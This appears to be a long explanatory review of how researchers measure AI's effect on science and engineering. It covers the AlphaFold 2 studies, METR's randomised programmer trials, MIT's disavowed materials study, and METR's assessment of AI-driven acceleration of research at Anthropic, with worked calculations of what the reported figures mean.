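|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that got the tool | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Laboratories that did not | 6 | 8 | +2 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at laboratories without the tool from the change at laboratories with it. Laboratories with the tool went from 10 papers to 14 and the others went from 6 to 8, so the estimated effect of the tool is 2 papers. Comparing the two groups only in the final year would give 6, but a gap of 4 existed before the tool arrived. Looking only at the change in laboratories with the tool would give 4, but the other laboratories also published more, perhaps because funding rose everywhere.

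The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can check whether the groups changed at similar rates in the years before the tool. If the first group's output was already growing faster, the extra 2 papers may reflect that trend. The method also fails if something else, such as a large grant, affects only one group at the same time, or if the comparison group starts using the tool without reporting it.

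"The same amount" can also mean either the same number of papers or the same percentage. The laboratories without the tool added 2 papers, an increase of a third. If the other group's output would also have grown by a third without the tool, it would have reached 13.3 papers, and the tool's contribution is 0.7 papers rather than 2. The choice matters most when the groups start far apart, and researchers should explain it.

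### AlphaFold 2 reached a whole field at once

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which affects what the protein does and which drugs can act on it. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2, a machine-learning tool from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. In November 2020, its predictions came close to experimental accuracy in a blind competition, which surprised many specialists. Google DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and predictions for more than 200 million proteins a year later, all for free.

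Few scientists probably planned for the release, and everyone got access on the same day, so the best laboratories had no head start. It also came 16 months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't explain the changes in the first year. But no group of biologists went without the predictions, so researchers have had to look for other comparisons, such as proteins for which a prediction added little.

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit their experimental results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) first counted the structures deposited there between 2017 and early 2024. After removing near-duplicates and some special cases, they had 61,638 structures, and the rate of deposits was almost unchanged after the release of AlphaFold 2. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period relied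 on data collected after the release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects. This part of the study compares the field only with its own past, so it would miss an AI effect that some other change had cancelled out.

The way biologists did the experiments changed much more. In the most common method, they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the protein's shape from the pattern. The last step is faster if they start from a template, which is a similar structure. Before AlphaFold 2, the template had to come from a related, already-solved protein. For proteins with no solved structural neighbour, just under half of the experiments used templates before the release, and that share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. The share rose by only five to seven points for proteins with close neighbours.

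Some of that difference arises because experiments on proteins with close neighbours already used templates more than 90% of the time, so their rate could not increase much. But researchers usually also report which template they used. By the end of the period, AlphaFold predictions made up over half of the reported templates for proteins without a sufficiently similar neighbour, compared with about 10% for other proteins. These records are much better evidence of AI's role than a change in timing alone, because readers can see from them which tool was used.

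### Did the predictions help other biologists?

Hill and Stein then used difference-in-differences to study research that builds on protein structures, such as work on what a protein does in a cell. The comparison group was the roughly 8% of proteins in their data that already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little new information. For the rest, AlphaFold 2 often provided the first detailed picture of the shape.

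The solved proteins had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers per protein as the unsolved ones, so Hill and Stein assumed that, without AlphaFold, research on both groups would have grown by the same percentage rather than by the same number of papers. Before 2021, research on the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. Papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite the main AlphaFold papers, which makes an unrelated cause less likely.

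A relative increase isn't necessarily an increase in the total. Suppose solved and unsolved proteins each get 100 papers a year, and AlphaFold 2 leads scientists to move nine papers' worth of work from the solved group to the unsolved one. Unsolved proteins then get 109 papers and solved proteins get 91, so the unsolved group gets about 20% more, but the total is still 200. Hill and Stein describe their result as a shift in the direction of research. Such a shift can be valuable, since neglected proteins may turn out to matter in disease, but it doesn't show that AI increased protein research by 20%.

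Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, which they measured by published experiments that test whether a small molecule acts on a protein. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies don't publish many of their tests, so the study could have missed an effect. Hill and Stein tentatively suggest that a protein's structure alone is not enough, because chemists also need evidence that the protein is involved in a disease, and gathering that evidence takes years of laboratory work.

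Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists, the group exposed to AlphaFold 2, with life scientists in other fields. The structural biologists' number of publications did not change relative to the others', but citations to their new projects rose by 10% and their publications in high-impact journals rose by 4%. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to use AlphaFold 2 successfully in their research, so simple comparisons of users and non-users are misleading.

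The scientists in Yu's comparison group work in other fields, but they can use the predictions too. If the predictions helped them, the difference between the groups understates the benefit to structural biologists. The extra citations could be due to better work, or to the added attention that papers attracted because of their connection with a famous AI system.

### Comparing AlphaFold 2 with other advances

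*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) is another large study, from the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. Google DeepMind, which has an obvious interest in the answer, supported the work. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson used citations to identify researchers who had built on AlphaFold 2, and compared them with researchers doing ordinary structural biology, matched on earlier characteristics. They also studied scientists who had built on other recent advances: rival AI methods for predicting proteins, prediction methods without AI, and other innovations in structural biology.

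The study's best feature is its comparison with other advances. Energetic, well-funded scientists tend to adopt any promising new method early. If adopters of AlphaFold 2 do better than average, but adopters of a new non-AI method do equally well, the advantage may have little to do with AI. Both groups may have benefited from a good new tool, or may have been ahead already.

Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 published 2.5% more papers than the baseline, a similar increase to that among adopters of the other advances. But they submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures than the baseline, a larger increase than for the other advances.

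The results for practical applications were mixed. Patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite work by AlphaFold 2's adopters, but the other advances had similar effects. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers that built on AlphaFold 2 as to cite ordinary structural biology papers. But the scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 saw no significant increase in clinical citations to their work as a whole. One possible reason is that scientists use AlphaFold 2 on the projects closest to medicine, which would have attracted clinical citations anyway. In *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?* (Richardson, 2026), one of the two researchers adds that five years may be too short for applications to appear, and that predicting structures is only a narrow part of developing a drug.

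Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that they can't fully separate the tool's effect from the qualities of the people who chose it. Citations are also an imperfect record of use, because some scientists cite AlphaFold 2 only as background and others use it without citing it. Hill and Stein found that only about 2% of protein papers cited the main AlphaFold papers in 2024, but thought the true influence was probably greater. Scientists who use a tool without disclosing it end up in the comparison group, which can make a helpful tool look less helpful than it is.

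### Why the studies disagree about experiments

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, used the fact that AlphaFold 2 predicts some proteins much more confidently than others. They compared changes in experimental work on well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins, while allowing for other differences that might have put the two on separate paths. Three studies of the same release now give quite different figures for the same activity:

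| Study | What it compares | Change in experimental structures |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | The whole field before and after July 2021 | Almost none |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 and those who did not | 45% to 49% more |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with full confident predictions and those with none | 41% more |

Adopters' output can rise sharply while the total stays nearly flat. If adopters used to produce 20 of every 100 structures and now produce 45% more, they produce 29. For the total to stay at 100, everyone else must have dropped from 80 to 71. Those others might have moved to other work, or the adopters might have been productive people who would have pulled ahead anyway, in which case part of the 45% reflects who adopted the tool rather than the tool's effect.

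The result from Mohnen and Gans is also relative, so it could reflect scientists moving from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones. But if that were the main cause, the average confidence of AlphaFold's predictions for newly solved proteins should have risen, and Hill and Stein found that it fell by about one point on a 100-point scale. Hill and Stein did remove near-identical structures deposited together, such as one protein bound to a series of different compounds, and Mohnen and Gans found the most growth in repeat studies of that kind. However, Hill and Stein saw a similar overall pattern, with more noise, when they put the duplicates back, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

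Mohnen and Gans also found that follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, while first structures of new proteins did not rise. The Innovation Growth Lab, by contrast, linked AlphaFold 2 to more novel structures. The studies define novelty differently, and a reader who saw only one could conclude that AI leads scientists to explore new areas or that it keeps them in familiar ones, depending on the study.

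### How a tool can matter while the count stays flat

The number of experimental structures, an obvious measure of structural biology, leaves out AlphaFold 2's main product, its predicted structures, even when a prediction saves a laboratory a year of work. Biologists had solved the structures of about 130,000 different proteins by experiment in half a century, and AlphaFold 2 added predictions for more than 200 million.

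Hill and Stein give the example of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who had spent years trying to understand how sperm and egg cells join. Her team knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for another protein suggested that it combined with two others on the sperm to connect with the egg. Nobody had solved that protein's shape or known its role in reproduction. Further experiments supported the idea, and the team published it in *Cell* in 2024. A discovery like this can depend on AI without raising the number of experimental structures.

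Opposite effects can also cancel out. Suppose biologists used to do 100 experiments a year. AlphaFold 2 makes 20 of them unnecessary because its predictions are good enough, but using its predictions as templates makes 20 harder experiments practical. The total is still 100, although a fifth of the experiments have changed. Biologists still have reasons to do experiments on proteins with good predictions. For example, a protein can change shape when it binds to a drug, while AlphaFold 2 typically predicts only its default shape.

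Finally, the bottleneck may be growing the crystals, which templates don't speed up. Scientists may then use the time they save on interpreting X-ray data to attempt harder proteins or do more careful work. Yu found unchanged publication numbers and more citations, which would fit that explanation. An outsider who finds a flat count should therefore ask what else the tool could have changed, but would still need evidence of those changes, since some flat counts hide no benefit. The AlphaFold evidence is persuasive because researchers found changes in templates, topics and citations.

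### Programmers who felt faster

Random assignment deals with selection better than any statistical adjustment, because chance decides who uses AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, established software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real jobs from those projects, such as fixing faults or adding features, and METR randomly decided for each of 246 jobs whether the programmer could use AI.

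Each programmer worked both with and without AI, so the comparison didn't depend on who liked the technology. Defining the jobs in advance also avoided a problem with earlier studies, which had often counted lines of code or completed changes. Those counts can rise with AI because the code is wordier or because people divide the same work into smaller pieces.

Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still put the saving at 20%. Outside experts had also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

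The measured times also came from the programmers, who recorded how long each job took. But it is much easier to remember how long you just worked than to judge how long the same job would have taken under other conditions, and most claims about AI's benefits require that judgement.

The 19% slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%, and it applies to people who knew their projects extremely well. Only 44% of them had used the main AI editor before. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster on set tasks. The 56% gain was for building a very basic web server, a self-contained job that resembles many examples in an AI model's training data. These results may all be correct for the work they measured. The slowdown was measured with early 2025 tools, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it doesn't show how the much more capable agents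 of late 2026 affect programmers' speed.

### Why the experiment became harder to repeat

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. In METR's February 2026 update, the returning programmers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster. Both results are consistent with no effect, because the margin of error runs from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new one.

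METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some programmers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

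For example, suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the programmer leaves three of the jobs that AI speeds up out of the experiment, only two of the remaining seven benefit, and the measured saving falls to about 14%. The random assignment of those seven jobs is still fair, but the result underestimates the saving across all ten.

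Some people also failed to finish jobs after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those jobs. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long any single job had taken. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and designs that assign each person to work with or without AI throughout. Each option has a drawback. Fixed tasks, for example, stop people from holding back jobs but may not resemble real work.

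The refusals suggest that programmers valued AI highly, but they don't show how much time it saved. Programmers in the first experiment also thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. By early 2026, programmers may well have been right that AI helped them, and METR thinks it likely that the benefit was greater than a year before. But the trial can't measure the size of that benefit, because programmers who were keen to use AI avoided taking part.

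### What self-reported gains are worth

Two other papers add to the first METR trial's evidence that people overestimate AI's help. Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found more consistent benefits in people's perceptions than in objective measurements. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains* (2026) covers two years of activity in 703 code repositories at a Norwegian public-sector organisation. Developers felt more productive with AI, but adopting it did not significantly increase their activity on measures such as changes and lines of code per week. Activity is a crude measure, though, because a count of added lines would miss the useful work of someone who replaces 500 tangled lines with 100 clear ones.

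Speedups reported in surveys can also overstate the value of AI's work. If AI builds a data dashboard in two hours instead of 20, the work is ten times faster. But if nobody would have built the dashboard by hand, AI did not save 18 hours, and the dashboard may or may not have been worth the two hours it took.

In May 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times faster with AI, but the median increase in value was between 1.4-fold and twofold, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents retrospectively put the increase in value at 1.3-fold in March 2025, when the first METR trial was measuring a slowdown. They were mostly different people from the trial's participants and did different work, so their estimate may have been right, but the trial shows that confident recollections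 are not enough to confirm it.

METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, and that knowledge may have made them more accurate or simply more cautious. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

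The size of the error in self-reported gains probably depends on the tool and the work, and in some jobs people may underestimate the benefit, so it would be wrong to subtract the first trial's 40 percentage points from every report. A statement such as "our engineers are twice as fast with AI" is good evidence that the engineers use and like AI, but weak evidence about how much sooner the product will be ready. The same caution applies to Anthropic's published staff surveys. Recorded times for similar jobs, with and without the tool, are much more convincing.

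### The materials study that MIT disavowed

In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper that seemed to provide the missing experiment on industrial research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) described 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. According to the paper, the company introduced an AI materials-design tool in three waves, starting in May 2022, and randomly chose which teams got it first. Teams with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

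As described, the design was better than that of any AlphaFold study, because random assignment should prevent selection bias and the paper followed ideas from the laboratory to new products. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited the paper. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it.

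On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper's withdrawal and said that the author was no longer at MIT. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings. Digital Watch's *Integrity concerns prompt MIT to reject AI innovation study* reports that they changed their position after a computer scientist from outside MIT raised concerns.

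MIT kept the details of its review confidential, so outsiders can't be certain which check would have exposed the problem. Checking the statistical method would probably not have been enough, because random assignment protects against selection bias but not against unreliable data. The most direct check would have been to ask the company whether it introduced the tool in three waves and supplied the records. Researchers often have good reasons to keep a company's name out of a paper, but a supervisor or journal editor can still contact the company in confidence.

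Outsiders could have checked the study's claims against patent records without anyone's cooperation. The US patent office generally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so by November 2024, roughly the first year of applications after the tool's supposed introduction should have been public. Few American companies employ more than a thousand materials researchers working on healthcare, optics and industrial manufacturing, so someone could have looked for one whose filings had jumped. The staggered introduction would have made the increase harder to see, and a company might file under several names, but finding no plausible candidate would have been a reason to ask for more proof.

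Materials scientists could also have checked whether the story made technical sense. The paper described a tool that was already generating useful recipes for very different kinds of materials in the spring of 2022. They could have asked which model it was, what data it had learned from, and how the laboratory had made and tested so many new compounds. Economists who study innovation can't be expected to know the answers, so it makes sense to consult a specialist.

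The disavowal removes a piece of evidence that AI helps materials scientists, but it doesn't show that AI fails to help them. The figures of 44%, 39% and 17% still appear in articles written before May 2025, and later writers may repeat them without citing the original source. By contrast, the Protein Data Bank is public, and METR has released the data from its programmer trials, so other researchers can check those results themselves.

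## How much AI is speeding up research at one AI company

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones, so their research is an obvious place to look for an AI effect. Outsiders normally see only the released models and what the company chooses to publish. In autumn 2026 METR, which had run the programmer trials, got a much closer look at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

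### What METR could see

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that METR kept the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI was helping and its forecasts for a future model, according to a METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

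METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers these dates among the most useful in the assessment. A model can help with research for months before its release, and some models are never released. An outsider who uses release dates in the dating test will therefore conclude that AI's influence began later than it did.

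METR's access was limited. It did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

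Even with perfect access, METR would have had no comparison group, because there is no version of Anthropic whose researchers work without AI. METR had to compare Anthropic with its own past and judge how much of the change was due to AI.

### What "twice as fast" measures

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score for comparing models. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then.

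| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval around the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall rates that would not have surprised METR | about 1.3 to 3 |

Brinsa points out that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about the scale itself. A capability score has no natural unit, so going from 150 to 160 points may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 160 to 170, depending on how one assumes the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on that assumption, and more precise test scores would not show which assumption is right. METR said that most of the alternatives fit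 the data about equally well.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the acceleration. The acceleration could also be understated, because the newest models score close to the maximum on many tests, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

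METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable answers. AP (2026) left out that restriction when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It is much less clear how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, makes the same reservation but still considers the central finding significant.

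A doubling alone is also not evidence that AI was involved. Epoch AI found that progress in the best score on its own public index had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024, which is nearly a doubling. That acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. So a new training method can apparently double the pace of progress without AI doing much of the research.

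### Where the 80% comes from

METR reached its figure partly by ruling out faster growth in computing power as the reason Anthropic's models had started to improve more quickly. Training with more computing power makes models better, and Anthropic had bought a great deal of it. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But quadrupling computing power every year would make models improve at a fast, steady rate, so it could explain an acceleration only if the growth itself had sped up. METR saw the internal figures for training and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

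Staff growth is harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so people never ran some experiments. With AI's help, the researcher said, they now tested many more ideas. Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. METR judged that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%".

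The number is a subjective estimate, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version. Outsiders can follow the argument about training compute, but they can't check how METR divided the credit between AI, hiring and other factors.

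In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees also said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which is sensible given how badly programmers judged their own speed in its first trial. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives a firmer figure. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that adjusts an AI model, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two models on a single task, and the gain over working without AI could be considerably larger.

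The 80% also describes only the acceleration in October 2026, whereas the factor of 1.9 describes the whole year since October 2025. Suppose AI added nothing to the pace at the start of that year, 20% after six months and 70% at the end, with steady increases in between. On average, it would have added about 28% to the old pace. Since the total increase was 90%, AI would account for only about 30% of the year's extra progress, even if it were responsible for most of the acceleration by the end.

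### What 80% of a doubling means

Suppose progress is now exactly twice as fast as before and AI caused exactly 80% of the acceleration. There are still at least three ways to calculate AI's effect from these figures.

The simplest is to add. The old rate is 1, the increase is 1, and AI gets 0.8 of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8. This works if the causes of faster progress add up. If they multiply, as the number of tests and the gain per test did, it makes more sense to divide the logarithm of the increase:

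AI's factor = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The remaining causes then contribute a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 = 2.

The third way is to compare today's rate of progress with what it would be without AI. If the other causes add 0.2 to the old rate, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times that rate without AI. With AI, it is progressing at 2 times the old rate, so AI's counterfactual contribution, expressed as a ratio, is 2/1.2, or about 1.67.

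| Overall acceleration | Old rate plus 80% of the increase | 80% on a logarithmic scale | Actual rate divided by rate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 | 2.14 |

Measuring AI's share of the speedup in months saved gives yet another percentage. Progress that used to take 12 months takes 6 at the doubled rate, and would take 10 at the rate of 1.2 without AI's contribution. AI therefore accounts for 4 of the 6 months saved, or 67%, although the calculation began with a share of 80%.

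In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, combines METR's figures of "about twice" and "about 80%" and concludes that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). That result is closer to the logarithmic figure of 1.74 or the ratio of 1.67, which both round to 1.7, than to the additive figure of 1.8.

The choice of method matters less than the uncertainty about the doubling. By every method, AI's factor is about 1.2 for an overall acceleration of 1.3 and above 2 for an acceleration of 3. If AI's share were 50% instead of 80%, the logarithmic method would give AI a factor of 1.41 for a doubling. A lot depends on the estimate, though the forecasters had reason to take it seriously. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment the biggest single influence on their new forecast, in which AI that can replace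 a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Before the assessment, even their most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026.

### Researchers and the computers they need

If AI doubles the pace of progress, it has to speed up the researchers by more than a factor of two, because researchers are only one of the things that progress depends on. They also need computers to test their ideas. A simple model of this, which Ryan Greenblatt set out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is:

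progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Here, progress means how fast the company improves its software, which is the methods and designs that make a model better for a given amount of training. Labour means research work by people or AI systems. Computing means the computing power used for experiments, not for training the final model.

Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labour but the company has the same number of computers for experiments. If the speed of progress scales with labour to the power of 0.55, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Doubling the speed with the same computers would take 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour. The exponent is an assumption that nobody has measured precisely, but as long as progress also depends on experiments, doubling labour alone would less than double the speed.

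Cotra uses a similar model to work backwards from METR's result. An AI model's capability depends on its software and its training compute. If growth in training compute has not accelerated, software has to account for the whole acceleration. For example, if software used to supply half of all progress, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to supply two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the required increase in labour is the square of that range, or four to nine times.

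Cotra thinks even this may be too low, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Keeping up the new pace would require more and more help from AI, so she suggests that researchers may now need a speed-up of about ten, meaning that each would do ten days' work in a day, including the thinking, reading and discussion. Employees reported a similar figure, 12, in their polls, but this is weak support because the polls are unreliable and Cotra's figure would change a lot with different assumptions. Greenblatt, writing earlier about Anthropic's Mythos model, thought even a fourfold speed-up of this kind was very unlikely.

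### Tadepalli's objection

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI did the work without a matching increase in computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible company would increase that computing power too. If AI lets researchers program ten ideas in the time that one used to take, the company has a strong incentive to buy enough computing power to test all ten. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments.

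Suppose AI doubles labour and Anthropic responds by doubling its research computing. The labour contributes a factor of 2^0.55 and the computing a factor of 2^0.45. Together they double progress:

2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 1.46 × 1.37 = 2

On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the doubling and computing for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, divides METR's 80% in these proportions. It attributes 44% of the whole acceleration (0.55 × 80%) to AI, 36% to research computing, and the remaining 20% to other causes.

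Some of the interviews support the idea. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work. Another said they were no longer limited by programming, only by ideas and computing power. These remarks show that computing power was valuable to the researchers, but not how much more of it they received.

The strongest reason for doubt, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is that the price of extra computing probably rises. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and from paying customers. The more it moves to experiments, the more valuable the uses it has to give up. With the same formula, and assuming that the company values each additional unit of progress equally, we can work out how much computing it would add:

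| Cost of one more unit of computing after each doubling of the total | Increase in research computing when AI doubles labour | AI's share of their joint effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.00 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times as high | 1.40 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times as high | 1.28 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.23 times | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times as high | 1.16 times | 85% | 68% |

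The last column multiplies AI's share of the joint effect by METR's 80%. AI's share of the whole acceleration stays below 50% only if the cost rises by less than about 15% with each doubling, which seems optimistic for a company competing for scarce chips. Tadepalli's partial answer is that if researchers and computers depend on each other more strongly than the formula assumes, AI's share of the joint effect stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples. AI could still account for up to 60% of the whole acceleration in that case.

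The argument also depends on Anthropic being able to increase its budget. Under the formula, a company with a fixed budget should spend 55% on labour and 45% on computing no matter how productive its researchers become, so AI would give it no reason to buy more computers. Anthropic's spending has grown enormously. Another possible reply to Tadepalli is that companies need time to move computing power between uses, but Tadepalli finds a long delay implausible because the leading laboratories constantly monitor how they allocate it.

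### Does computing bought because of AI count as AI's effect?

Suppose Tadepalli is right about the quantities, and AI and research computing have both doubled. How much difference AI made depends on what Anthropic would have done without it:

- If Anthropic bought the extra computers only because AI had made its researchers more productive, it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra computing without AI. Progress would have stayed at the old rate, so AI's counterfactual contribution is the whole doubling.
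- If Anthropic would have bought the computers anyway, progress would have been 1.37 times as fast without AI. AI raised it from 1.37 to 2, which is 63% of the increase.

Computing bought because of AI should therefore count as AI's effect when the question is what would have happened without AI. The same reasoning applied to cheaper rocket tests. Tadepalli's charitable reading is that METR counted the computing this way. If so, the 80% and the 44% could both be correct for the same events.

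The lower figure is more useful for estimating what would happen if a government limited computing for experiments. If such a limit had kept Anthropic from adding computing, doubling the labour would have made progress only 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli therefore thinks the result favours rules that restrict research computing. Someone who heard only that AI caused 80% of the acceleration might wrongly conclude that such rules would have little effect.

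It is still unclear how much of its computing Anthropic bought because AI was helping with research. The company also needs computers to serve its customers, and it would probably have expanded its experiments somewhat anyway as its income grew. The best evidence would be a monthly record of computing used for experiments, alongside the dates on which employees got each new model. If research computing jumped after a much better model became available, and grew faster than it had in earlier years, Tadepalli's account would be more convincing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing as one of three things the company proposes to report. Anthropic would have to report it regularly for the figures to show a change.

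### What Anthropic told the public in August

In its August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (as reported by Benzinga, 2026). The company also said it had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement.

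METR read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain whether the speed-up had reached two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

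METR's criticism is fair. The public statement was compatible with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. Nobody can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2 when reasonable analyses of the scores range from 1.1 to 2.9.

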